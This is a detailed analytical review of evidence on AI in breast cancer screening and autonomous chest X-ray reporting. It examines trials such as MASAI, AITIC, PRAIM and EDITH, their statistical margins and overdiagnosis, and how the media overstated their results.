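The trial used a non-inferiority margin of 5%, relative to double reading, for both detection and recall. Detection met the margin and was also statistically superior. Recall failed because even the lower end of its confidence interval, a 9.0% increase, was above the margin. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, wrote that recall had achieved non-inferiority, but according to the trial's abstract, it had not. The trial's registration, reproduced in CenterWatch's *Artificial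 Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*, included a prediction of non-inferiority on both measures.

The published percentages imply about 220 additional recalls for the 30 additional cancers, or roughly seven per cancer. At Hovda and colleagues' rates of one minute per read and one hour per recall, the AI workflow would save about 664 hours of reading, but the extra recalls would take up about 220 of those hours.

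#### Results for 2D mammography and tomosynthesis

Nearly all the extra detection came from ordinary 2D mammography, as did the rise in recalls:

| | 2D mammography | Tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 17,333 | 13,968 |
| Change in human reads | −62.1% | −65.5% |
| Change in cancers found per 1,000 women | +1.6 | Little change |
| Change in recall rate | +1.3 percentage points | Little change |
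| Cancers that double reading found among excluded examinations | 2 | 9 |

Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* described the results as consistent across both types of imaging, but only the workload results were consistent.

#### Cancers among the excluded examinations

The AI workflow excluded 19,917 examinations from human reading, and double reading found 11 cancers among them. That is a false omission rate of 0.055%, or about one in 1,800. Based on the reductions in reading, the rate works out at about one in 1,000 for tomosynthesis and one in 5,400 for 2D mammography, but 11 cancers are too few to measure the difference precisely. The 11 cancers were 5.6% of the cancers that double reading found.

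According to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), 10 of the 11 cancers in excluded examinations had been detected by only one of the two radiologists, which suggests that the signs were subtle. ScreenPoint, which makes Transpara, contrasts these 11 cancers with 54 that radiologists missed without AI. But the AI workflow also missed 13 cancers in examinations that radiologists read with the model's help, for a total of 24 of the 252 cancers that the two workflows found between them.

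The trial removed low-risk examinations from the radiologists' lists and also gave the radiologists AI support with the rest. All 54 cancers that only the AI workflow found were in examinations that radiologists read. Removing the low-risk examinations may have contributed indirectly through the prevalence effect, since it raised the share of examinations with cancer on the radiologists' lists from 0.8% to 2.1%. The AI support could also explain the gain, and the trial cannot separate the two effects.

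If the programme had only excluded the low-risk examinations, and radiologists had read the rest as they did without AI, it would have found 187 cancers instead of 198. This 5.6% fall is slightly more than the margin the trial allowed. AITIC is therefore good evidence for the combined workflow on 2D mammograms, but much weaker evidence that rule-out alone would preserve detection.

#### Follow-up of the excluded women

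Because double reading ran in parallel, the 11 women with cancers in excluded examinations were still diagnosed. But as in other paired studies, interval cancers cannot be used to determine which workflow is safer, a limitation OncoDaily also notes.

Follow-up could still show how many cancers both workflows missed among the excluded examinations. The programme screens women every two years, so the last participants were due to return in January 2026. The current false omission rate counts only cancers that double reading found, so linking later diagnoses to the original scores would make it more complete.

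Researchers quoted in Radiology Business say that leaving examinations unread would require automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the model. ScreenPoint says that neither Transpara's American clearance nor its European certificate covers rule-out.

### PRAIM: AI in the German screening programme

PRAIM ran in routine screening at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists could read each examination in their usual software or in a viewer made by the Berlin company Vara, which offered the "normal" tag and the safety net described earlier. Eisemann and colleagues, two of whom worked at Vara, analysed data from 461,818 women. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used Vara's viewer, including 152,970 for whom only one did.

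#### How radiologists' choices affected the comparison

Radiologists could see which examinations had a "normal" tag before they chose a viewer. Some read the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the others, so the control group had a larger share of suspicious mammograms. The usual software could enlarge all four images at once, which Vara's viewer could not do for part of the study. It also made it easier to share notes at the consensus conference with colleagues who were not using AI.

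The researchers learned of this during data collection and had to change their analysis plan. For each examination, they estimated the probability, e, that it would be in the AI group, based on which radiologists read it and whether it had a "normal" tag. They used overlap weighting, which gives examinations in the AI group a weight of 1 − e and those in the control group a weight of e.

If a pair of radiologists used Vara's viewer for 90 of 100 tagged examinations, e is 0.9. Each of the 90 examinations in the AI group then counts as 0.1 and each of the 10 in the control group counts as 0.9, so both groups have a total weight of 9. The method gives little weight to radiologists who almost always or almost never used the AI viewer, because they provide little basis for comparison.

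| | AI group, unweighted | Control group, unweighted | AI group, weighted | Control group, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

After weighting, the AI group had a 17.6% higher detection rate (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Its recall rate was 2.5% lower, but the interval ran from 6.5% lower to 1.7% higher, so the difference could be due to chance.

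The AI group recalled more women before weighting but fewer after it. Its mammograms looked less suspicious, so correcting for the "normal" tag alone should have widened the original gap. The reversal probably came from correcting for which radiologists read each examination. If radiologists who recalled many women used the AI viewer more often, AI would have appeared to increase recalls in the unweighted figures.

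Eisemann and colleagues obtained similar results with several other adjustment methods. They also ran a placebo analysis, which applied the same method to an imaginary intervention with no effect. It produced an average difference in detection of 0.8% (interval −9.9% to +11.6%). This makes a very large remaining bias unlikely, but a bias of around 10% is still compatible with the result. PRAIM therefore supports a gain in detection more strongly than it supports the figure of 17.6%.

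#### What kinds of cancer the AI group found

About 60% of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells remain inside the milk ducts. The rate of DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while the rate of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a change that could be due to chance. Some DCIS would never become invasive, so part of the increase may be overdiagnosis. Other additional cases may be cancers that would have appeared later at a more advanced stage.

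The AI group also had a lower rate of grade 3 (highest-grade) invasive cancers, at 0.6 per 1,000 compared with 0.8. Reading with AI could have lowered this rate only if radiologists missed some of these cancers, but chance or a remaining difference between the groups could also explain it.

#### The safety net in practice

Radiologists accepted 1,077 safety-net alerts, which led to 541 recalls. Of those recalls, 204 (about 38%) found cancer, compared with 14.5% of recalls across the whole AI group.

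Eisemann and colleagues state that the programme would have missed all 204 cancers without the safety net. But the software showed an alert when one radiologist had judged an examination unsuspicious, and the other radiologist may have flagged some of the same women. The number found only because of the safety net could therefore be lower.

Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, so those alerts led to no further tests. The study therefore does not yet show which of them were false alarms and which pointed to cancers that the radiologists missed. The researchers planned to examine these cases in a follow-up two to three years after screening.

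#### What the "normal" tag implies for rule-out

The model tagged 154,891 examinations in the AI group as normal. Radiologists still sent 8,032 of them to a consensus conference and recalled 1,905 of the women, of whom 20 had cancer. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 tagged examinations.

These figures correspond to 1.3 cancers per 10,000 tagged examinations in the AI group and 2.3 in the control group. One possible explanation is that radiologists looked less carefully when Vara's viewer showed a "normal" tag. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations, compared with 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. But the cancer counts are small, and radiologists recalled a slightly higher share of women with tagged examinations in the AI group than in the control group.

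Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations. Human reads would have fallen by 56.7%. Compared with the control group, the AI group would have had a 16.7% higher detection rate and a 15.0% lower recall rate. They devised this scenario after the study, and the estimates depend on the same weighting as the main results.

Rule-out would have lost 1.2% of the cancers found in PRAIM's AI group (20 of 1,679), compared with 5.6% of the cancers that double reading found in AITIC. Nine of AITIC's 11 lost cancers were in tomosynthesis examinations, which PRAIM did not include. AITIC's standard readers also worked without AI, whereas PRAIM's radiologists could see the "normal" tags. If the tags made the radiologists less likely to notice a cancer, PRAIM would underestimate the number of cancers lost.

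### Before-and-after studies in Denmark and the United States

Other services have compared results from before and after they introduced AI. This avoids PRAIM's problem of radiologists choosing when to use AI, but other changes over time could also affect the results.

Lauritzen and colleagues made such a comparison in Denmark in *Early indicators of the impact of using AI in mammography screening for breast cancer* (2024). Their earlier Danish work had only simulated the use of AI. Louis, Wakelin and colleagues report in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (2026) that the 2024 study found a 17% higher detection rate and a lower recall rate with AI.

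A change in who attends screening could produce such a difference. In PRAIM's control group, the weighted recall rate was 96.5 per 1,000 at a first screen and 25.7 at later ones. If first screens rose from 17% to 22% of all examinations, the overall recall rate would rise by about 9% even if radiologists read as before. Detection would rise by about 2%, because cancer rates differ less between first and later screens. A fall in the share of first screens could instead make AI appear to reduce recalls.

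#### ASSURE: a second review of selected examinations

Louis and colleagues used a before-and-after design in ASSURE, a study of 579,583 tomosynthesis examinations at 109 American sites. A single radiologist read each examination. In the new workflow, the radiologist also saw a model's markings and its four-level rating of suspicion. If the model's score was above a threshold but the radiologist had not recalled the woman, a breast imaging specialist reviewed the examination. A specialist who agreed with the model discussed the case with the first radiologist, who made the final decision.

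| | Before AI | With AI | Relative change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 370,692 | 208,891 | |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.59 | 5.58 | +21.6% (12.9% to 31.0%) |
| Recall rate | 10.6% | 11.1% | +5.7% (4.1% to 7.3%) |
| Share of recalls that found cancer | 4.35% | 5.01% | +15.0% (7.0% to 23.7%) |

This workflow added reads, because specialists reviewed 16,763 examinations (8.0% of the total) in addition to the usual single reading. It produced about six additional recalls for each additional cancer detected, slightly fewer than in AITIC. Cancer detection increased by 20.4% to 22.7% in every racial, ethnic and breast density group that the researchers had chosen in advance.

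AITIC found little change in detection for tomosynthesis, but its standard workflow already had two readers. A single reader leaves more cancers for a model or a second person to find. Louis and colleagues cite an estimate that double reading every American examination would raise detection by 11%, and argue that their workflow raised it more while sending far fewer cases to a second reader. But that estimate comes from a 2004 publication, and ASSURE did not compare the two approaches directly.

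The study also cannot separate the effect of the model's markings from the effect of the specialist review. Some of the first readers were general radiologists, so part of the gain may have come from giving selected cases to someone with more expertise. This matters for wider use because general radiologists interpret about 70% of American screening mammograms, according to DeepHealth's *Study shows AI can bring specialist-level breast cancer detection to more patients*, a company article about a later analysis that builds on ASSURE.

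The earlier period ran from September 2021 to May 2022, and the later one from August to December 2022. Louis and colleagues included only radiologists who had read enough examinations in both periods, and excluded the first two months with AI to allow time for radiologists to get used to it. The gain remained after they adjusted for age, race and ethnicity, breast density and the individual radiologist. But all the examinations with AI came from the later period, so adjustment could not separate the effect of AI from other, unmeasured changes over time.

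All of the researchers were employees, shareholders or consultants of DeepHealth, which makes the model, and outside researchers cannot access the data. The study lacked enough follow-up to report interval cancers or the stage of the cancers found, so it cannot show whether the additional detections spared women a later or more advanced diagnosis.

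## Randomised trials in breast screening and the outcomes they measure

A randomised trial assigns the workflow at random, which avoids the main weaknesses of the comparisons in PRAIM and ASSURE. MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), in south-west Sweden, was the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening. According to Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, MASAI was still the only such trial with results in early 2026.

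### How MASAI worked

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites, and 172 declined to take part. After each woman's mammogram, the hospital's image system randomly assigned her to AI-supported reading or to double reading without AI. The 105,934 women in the trial did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

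*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the AI workflow. Two radiologists read each examination with the top Transpara score of 10, and one radiologist read each of the others, about 92% of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious places on the image, and radiologists turned on these marks after a first look without them. The software added an extra flag to the 1% or so of examinations with the highest scores. Radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of them.

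The radiologists in MASAI could see the score of every examination before they read it. Lång and colleagues chose this deliberately, expecting radiologists to recall fewer healthy women if they knew that cancer was rare among low scores, and to miss fewer cancers if they knew that it was common among high scores. MASAI therefore tested the combined effect of fewer second reads, marks on the image, and knowledge of the score.

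The researchers published their results in three papers because the outcomes became available at different times.

| Outcome | When a trial can report it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and recalls | Within months | No measure of benefit to patients |
| Cancer detection rate | Within months | Rises with overdiagnosis |
| Type and stage of the cancers found | Within months | Leaves out the cancers that screening missed |
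| Interval cancer rate | After two or three years | Few cases, so the groups must be very large |
| Sensitivity | After two or three years | Rises with overdiagnosis |
| Deaths from breast cancer | After many years | Even fewer differences to count |

### Workload, recalls and cancers found

The 2023 paper reported a safety check on the first 80,033 women. The researchers feared that single reading might miss cancers, and they could have stopped the trial if detection in the AI group had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The detection rate in that group was 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 under double reading, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

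*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) later reported the results for all the women.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Reads, including consensus meetings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
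| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 29% more cancers found at screening (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). It also had 83 more recalls, 76 of which correspond to the additional cancers, so only seven more healthy women had needless tests. AITIC had about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer. The difference may be partly because the Swedish radiologists already recalled very few women and dismissed most of the model's strongest warnings.

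The gain in detection seems to have grown during the trial. Subtracting the first paper's figures from the final ones leaves about 26,000 women, with 94 cancers found in the AI group and 59 in the group without AI, or roughly 7.2 and 4.6 per 1,000. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the software and came to trust it more. This cannot explain why detection without AI fell from 5.1 to 4.6 per 1,000, so chance probably contributed too.

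MASAI's 29% gain is also much larger than the average in other research. Sossavi and colleagues found almost no difference in detection between AI workflows and double reading across their 13 studies (ratio 1.01, interval 0.96 to 1.07). Many of those studies used stored mammograms, so women flagged only by the model had no further tests, and the comparison probably understates what AI can add. ScreenTrustCAD did follow up the model's flags and still found only 4% more cancers. Hernström and colleagues think the two trials' results might differ because they used different software, or because MASAI's radiologists saw the model's output while they were reading.

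#### Reads and hours

The number of reads fell by 44.2%. This figure counts a consensus meeting, in which two radiologists discuss a difficult case, as two reads. Both groups had around 2,000 meetings, so if each radiologist spent as long on a discussion as on five reads, the reduction would be about 38%.

Lång and colleagues estimated, rather than measured, the time saved for the first 80,000 women. They assumed that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, which gives a saving of about 740 hours, or 4.6 months of one radiologist's work. At the same speed, the saving for the whole trial would be about 970 hours. The true figure is probably lower, because the workflow removed second reads of low-risk mammograms, which tend to be quick. In PRAIM, radiologists spent about half as long on examinations tagged as normal as on those without a tag or an alert. The 83 additional recalls would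 also take about 83 hours at Hovda and colleagues' rate of one hour each.

#### The lowest scores

The safety analysis also gives a rough estimate of how many cancers rule-out would have missed. Among 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, the single reader found six cancers, or about one in 5,000, which is similar to AITIC's rate for 2D mammography. Leaving these examinations unread would have removed two thirds of the remaining reads and missed at most six of the 244 cancers found in the AI group. But the radiologists knew these women had low scores and may have overlooked other cancers for that reason.

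Lång and colleagues took the unchanged false positive rate as a sign that the scores had not caused harmful automation bias. But that rate can only show whether radiologists followed the model in recalling women who did not have cancer. If a radiologist trusts a low score and misses a cancer, it appears later as an interval cancer or at the next screen.

### Non-inferiority and the "12% reduction"

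Interval cancers were MASAI's primary outcome, which determined the trial's size. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, and a workflow that found many harmless cancers but missed dangerous ones would not reduce their number. For women who had reached the end of the screening programme, MASAI counted cancers diagnosed within two years of screening as interval cancers.

MASAI's non-inferiority margin was a ratio of 1.20 between the groups, meaning that the researchers would accept up to 20% more interval cancers with AI in return for less reading. The observed ratio was 0.88, and the AI workflow passed because the whole 95% confidence interval, 0.65 to 1.18, lay below 1.20.

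The trial narrowly met its 20% margin for interval cancers and would have missed a margin of 15%. Choosing the margin means judging how many missed cancers a given saving is worth. A 20% increase would have been about 0.35 more interval cancers per 1,000 women, or 19 among the 53,000 in the AI group.

The results do not support Lång and colleagues' secondary hypothesis that AI reduces interval cancers. The whole confidence interval would have to lie below 1.00 to support it, but the interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The groups differed by 11 cancers. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance in about four out of ten such trials (p = 0.41).

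Much of the coverage nevertheless treated the ratio of 0.88 as an established reduction:

- Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "12 per cent fewer interval cancers".
- ScreenPoint Medical's *MASAI RCT* (2026) put the 12% in its headline and credited the company's software.
- Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, wrote of "significant decreases".
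- A radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) called the 12% a clinically relevant improvement.

Allegretto also reported a 12% reduction, under a headline that had AI finding *more* interval cancers.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 12% reduction in interval cancers, a trial would need about 1,900 of them, which at MASAI's rates means about 1.2 million women. MASAI had 175 interval cancers. Its planners had expected 100,000 women to give at least an 80% chance of ruling out a 20% increase. With so few interval cancers, the observed ratio had to be below about 0.89 to rule out that increase. If the two workflows were equally good, fewer than one in four such trials would produce a ratio that low.

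The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more dangerous kinds. Gommers and colleagues counted 75 invasive interval cancers in the AI group compared with 89 in the control group, 38 compared with 48 that were larger than 2 cm or otherwise locally advanced, and 43 compared with 59 that were "non-luminal A", a group of molecular subtypes with a poorer prognosis. They reported these counts descriptively, without significance tests. For the non-luminal A cancers, a rough calculation gives a ratio of 0.73 with a confidence interval from 0.49 to 1.08, so even the largest of these differences could be due to chance.

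### Why sensitivity can rise without preventing interval cancers

The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% was statistically significant (p = 0.031), which may seem to contradict the uncertain result for interval cancers. The explanation is in the formula. MASAI calculated sensitivity as the cancers found at screening divided by those cancers plus the interval cancers:

- AI-supported reading: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%
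- double reading: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. More than two thirds of the improvement in sensitivity therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, whether or not finding them benefited the women. An overdiagnosed cancer, one that would never have caused symptoms, raises both the detection rate and sensitivity.

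Published estimates of overdiagnosis range from 0% to over 50% of cancers, according to *Estimations of overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening*, but a published response to that article argues that the estimates from randomised trials are consistent with each other.

Randomisation offers a way to look for it. Chance should have given MASAI's two groups about the same number of cancers at the start, so earlier detection in one group should lead to fewer diagnoses there later. By the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. The AI group had 76 more at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards, which leaves a surplus of 65. Combining the counts from the 2025 and 2026 papers shows which cancers make up the surplus:

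| Type of cancer | AI group: at screening + interval | Double reading: at screening + interval | Surplus in AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| In situ | 68 + 7 = 75 | 45 + 4 = 49 | 26 |
| Invasive, non-luminal A | 98 + 43 = 141 | 77 + 59 = 136 | 5 |
| Invasive, luminal A or unclassified | 172 + 32 = 204 | 140 + 30 = 170 | 34 |
| All | 338 + 82 = 420 | 262 + 93 = 355 | 65 |

The more aggressive, non-luminal A cancers fit the pattern of earlier detection. The AI group had 21 more of them at screening and 16 fewer as interval cancers, so the totals are almost equal. The AI group's surplus consists almost entirely of in situ cancers and the slower-growing luminal A type. Detecting more of these at screening had not reduced the number found as interval cancers by the end of follow-up.

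Some of the surplus may be cancers that the next screen will find in the other group, and some may be overdiagnosis or chance. Hernström and colleagues stress that AI did not increase detection of low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, the kind most likely to be harmless. Each group had three such cases, and 12 of the 21 additional in situ cases were high-grade. Among invasive cancers, however, 33 of the 53 additional cases were grade I, the least aggressive.

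A screening method that works by finding cancers earlier should eventually reduce the number of advanced cancers, as well as find more small ones. In MASAI, radiologists using AI found 58 more invasive cancers of up to 2 cm, but about the same number of larger ones (44 compared with 48). With interval cancers included, there were 82 larger cancers in the AI group and 96 in the other group. This difference is in the expected direction but small enough to be due to chance.

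Lång told Allegretto that her team plans to study the next screening round. If the additional cancers were early detections, the double-reading group should have more cancers in that round than the AI group. The comparison will be harder to interpret if radiologists use AI for both groups in that round, because the software could find overdiagnosed cancers in women who were first screened without it. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already begun introducing AI-supported screening.

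#### Deaths from breast cancer

Screening aims to prevent deaths, but a trial of reading methods can hardly detect a difference in deaths. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, the British programme carries out around 2.1 million screens a year and prevents about 1,300 deaths, or one per 1,600 screens. If AI made screening 10% more effective, it would prevent one further death per 16,000 screens, or about three among the women in MASAI's AI group. Researchers therefore use interval cancers and the number of advanced cancers as substitutes.

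### EDITH and other trials

MASAI's radiologists all worked at one unit in Malmö and used one make of scanner and one AI product. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience. The trial did not record ethnicity. It is therefore strong evidence about one workflow in one service, but weaker evidence about how a different product would perform elsewhere.

A much larger British trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), will test AI in about 30 screening centres. The government announced it in February 2025, and BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported plans to start that April with five AI systems. Recruitment began in Cambridge on 23 November 2026, according to NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?*, and by then there were four systems. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare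 professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women, which NHS England rounds up to nearly 700,000.

Chance decides which of three workflows a centre uses on each clinic day:

| Group | Workflow |
|---|---|
| Control | Two people read every mammogram |
| AI as second reader | One person reads every mammogram, then AI looks for cancers that the reader may have missed |
| AI triage | AI scores the mammogram first. One person reads it if the score is low, and two if it is high |

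In both AI groups, disagreements and all mammograms with a very high score go to human arbitration. University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) states that at least one human expert will look at every image. For a short period at each centre, two people will also read every mammogram, with the AI result available, so that staff can check the system and get used to it.

EDITH can test several things that MASAI could not. It compares two uses of AI, replacing the second reader and triage, with double reading in the same centres, so the results will show whether the choice of workflow matters. Each centre will use one randomly chosen AI system, and the centres have different scanners. About seven centres will use each system, which is too few for a strong direct comparison of the four, so the researchers will also run all four on the trial's stored mammograms. They will report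 results by ethnicity, breast density and socioeconomic status, and will measure costs.

The main outcomes are detection and recall. The researchers consider one additional cancer detected per 1,000 women a worthwhile gain, a figure they took from MASAI, and will accept no more than two additional recalls per 1,000. With 220,000 women per group and a recall rate of 4% to 5%, chance alone could shift the result by more than one recall per 1,000, so the observed increase would have to be below about one per 1,000 to meet that limit. The increase in MASAI was 1.5 per 1,000.

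Interval cancers are a secondary outcome in EDITH, but the trial should measure them far more precisely than MASAI did. At the English rate of about 3 per 1,000, each group would have around 660 interval cancers. The ratio between two groups would be uncertain by roughly 11% in either direction, compared with about 30% in MASAI. Assigning whole clinic days instead of individual women will widen EDITH's margin a little. Despite its greater precision, EDITH would have only about a 60% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%.

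*A Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance* (Elmore and Miglioretti, 2025) is the protocol for a US trial that will also measure detection and recall. Because a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram in the United States, the trial should show what AI assistance adds to one reader, not whether AI can replace a second.

If EDITH takes three years to recruit, it will not have complete results on interval cancers until about the end of 2032 at the earliest, when the last women finish their three-year screening interval. More than a fifth of Britain's breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030, according to the president of the Royal College of Radiologists, quoted in LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*. The software will also have changed before those results arrive. The MASAI team plans to keep its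 mammograms so that researchers can run newer versions on them and compare the results with the known outcomes. This could show whether a new version scores the same cancers higher, but not how radiologists would respond to it.

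## Chest X-rays and retinal photographs closed without a clinician

In all the prospective breast screening studies and trials described so far, a person read every mammogram, within the AI workflow or alongside it. But companies already sell software that closes chest X-rays and retinal photographs without a person reading them. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, is certified in Europe to identify normal chest X-rays and remove them from the radiologist's list, according to Sectra (2026), the Swedish company that bought Oxipit that April.

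### How much work ChestLink could remove

Plesner, Müller and colleagues, in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), tested ChestLink on stored X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. The software classifies each X-ray as "high confidence normal" or not. Two chest radiologists set the reference standard, and a third settled disagreements.

| | ChestLink | Original radiology reports |
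|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, any abnormality | 99.1% (1,090 of 1,100) | 72.3% (779 of 1,078) |
| Sensitivity, critical abnormality | 99.8% (616 of 617) | 93.5% (558 of 597) |
| Specificity | 28.0% (120 of 429) | 91.8% |

The comparison makes the radiologists look worse than they were. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*, 190 of the 299 abnormalities missing from their reports were unremarkable findings, which these hospitals do not routinely report. Plesner and colleagues add that a radiologist could probably match ChestLink's sensitivity by calling most X-rays abnormal, though this would be useless in a clinic.

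ChestLink cleared 28% of the normal X-rays, but only 28% of all the X-rays were normal, so the correctly cleared ones made up 7.8% of the total (0.28 × 0.28). At a clinic for routine health checks where 95% of X-rays were normal, ChestLink would clear about 27% of the total at the same specificity. As with mammograms, the share of reading time saved could be smaller than the share of X-rays cleared, because normal X-rays are often the quickest to report.

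ChestLink also cleared 10 abnormal X-rays. Only one had a critical finding, a faint pneumonia in a 44-year-old man with chest pain and breathlessness. According to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023), the original radiology report had also missed it, and a CT scan five hours later showed the disease. The other nine had minor findings, such as an extra rib or slight wear in the spine. Whether these count as errors depends on the definition of "normal", and Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that there is no consensus on that definition.

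### Equal sensitivity, unequal harm

Plesner's team used a broader definition in a second retrospective study, published in 2024, of 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals. They called an X-ray "unremarkable" if it showed nothing abnormal or only minor findings from a list fixed in advance. By that standard, 730 X-rays were unremarkable and 1,231 were "remarkable". They tested a different commercial tool at several thresholds:

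| Sensitivity for remarkable X-rays | Unremarkable X-rays cleared | Share of all X-rays cleared | Remarkable X-rays cleared by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 24.5% (about 179) | 9% | About 1 |
| 99.0% | 47.1% (about 344) | 18% | About 12 |
| 98.0% | 52.7% (about 385) | 21% | About 25 |

Lowering the sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% clears about 15 more unremarkable X-rays for each additional miss. Lowering it further to 98.0% clears only about three more for each additional miss, so a hospital would need a strong reason to do so.

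The team also set the tool's threshold so that it had the same sensitivity as the original radiology reports, 87.2%. The tool and the reports then each missed 158 remarkable X-rays. One radiologist graded the seriousness of each miss without knowing whether the tool or the report had made it. A miss was critical if the radiologist would have called the referring doctor immediately, checked that someone had already acted on the finding, or stated in the report that the patient needed follow-up imaging.

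| Seriousness of the miss | AI tool | Radiology reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 (2.2% of remarkable X-rays) | 14 (1.1%) |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |

A missed tumour and a missed trivial scar each count as one error when sensitivity is calculated, so two readers with equal sensitivity can differ greatly in the harm their errors cause. In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), Plesner suggests that radiologists make less serious errors because they interpret findings using information about the patient's condition that the tool lacks. Radiologists may also see a trivial finding and choose not to report it, which would count as a miss in this study.

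The tool's scoring method may also have contributed. It gave each X-ray a probability for each of 85 findings, and the highest of these, after scaling, became the overall score. The score therefore reflects how likely a finding is, but not how much it matters. At the 98.0% threshold, the tool missed a tumour that resembled a harmless thickening of the lung's lining, although the radiologist had referred the patient for a CT scan.

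Plesner concludes that a tool must be more sensitive than a radiologist before it can safely replace one. At all three thresholds in the first table, the tool had fewer critical misses than the original reports. The team still wanted a prospective trial of one of these thresholds before hospitals adopted the method widely.

### Hospital patients and healthy people

How many X-rays a tool can clear depends heavily on who is being examined. In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies, only two of them prospective. The table uses counts from five of these studies. Vasilev and colleagues reconstructed some of the counts from published accuracy figures.

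| People examined | X-rays | Abnormal | Cleared by the software | Share of abnormal X-rays missed | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospital patients (Plesner and colleagues, 2023) | 1,529 | 72% | 8.5% | 0.9% | 7.7% |
| Singapore hospital patients | 20,944 | 61% | 28.6% | 2.4% | 5.0% |
| South Korean health checks | 5,887 | 11% | 42.9% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Visa applicants in the United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 1.5% | 71.5% | 3.8% | 0.08% |
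| General population in India | 1,012,851 | 0.3% | 99.8% | 33.3% | 0.1% |

The Indian system missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, yet only one in a thousand of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal. ChestLink missed fewer than one abnormal X-ray in a hundred, but one in 13 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal. The Indian system's low false omission rate mainly reflects how rare abnormalities were, as in the Mirai data, so a supplier could make a poor system look good by testing it on healthy people.

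The studies also define "abnormal" differently, so readers cannot use the table to rank the products. ChestLink cleared 28% of the normal X-rays in Denmark, but the review reports this figure as its share of all X-rays. Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for clinical practice, although they also say that trials under real conditions are scarce.

In the Singapore hospital study, one of the two prospective ones, software sorted X-rays into normal, non-urgent and urgent. Of the 5,989 it classified as normal, 299 were abnormal.

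### Moscow's 575,549 examinations

The other prospective study took place in Moscow, where city clinics perform about two million preventive and diagnostic chest examinations a year. Many use fluorography, a form of chest X-ray common in Russian mass screening. The Moscow Government (2024) announced that from May 2024 software would issue reports on normal examinations directly to patients' electronic records. Examinations with a suspected abnormality would go to a radiologist, who would report within 24 hours.

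Until September, radiologists were to recheck the software's normal results within 48 hours and add their own reports, so that patients would have both. The city planned to decide afterwards whether to continue without this check.

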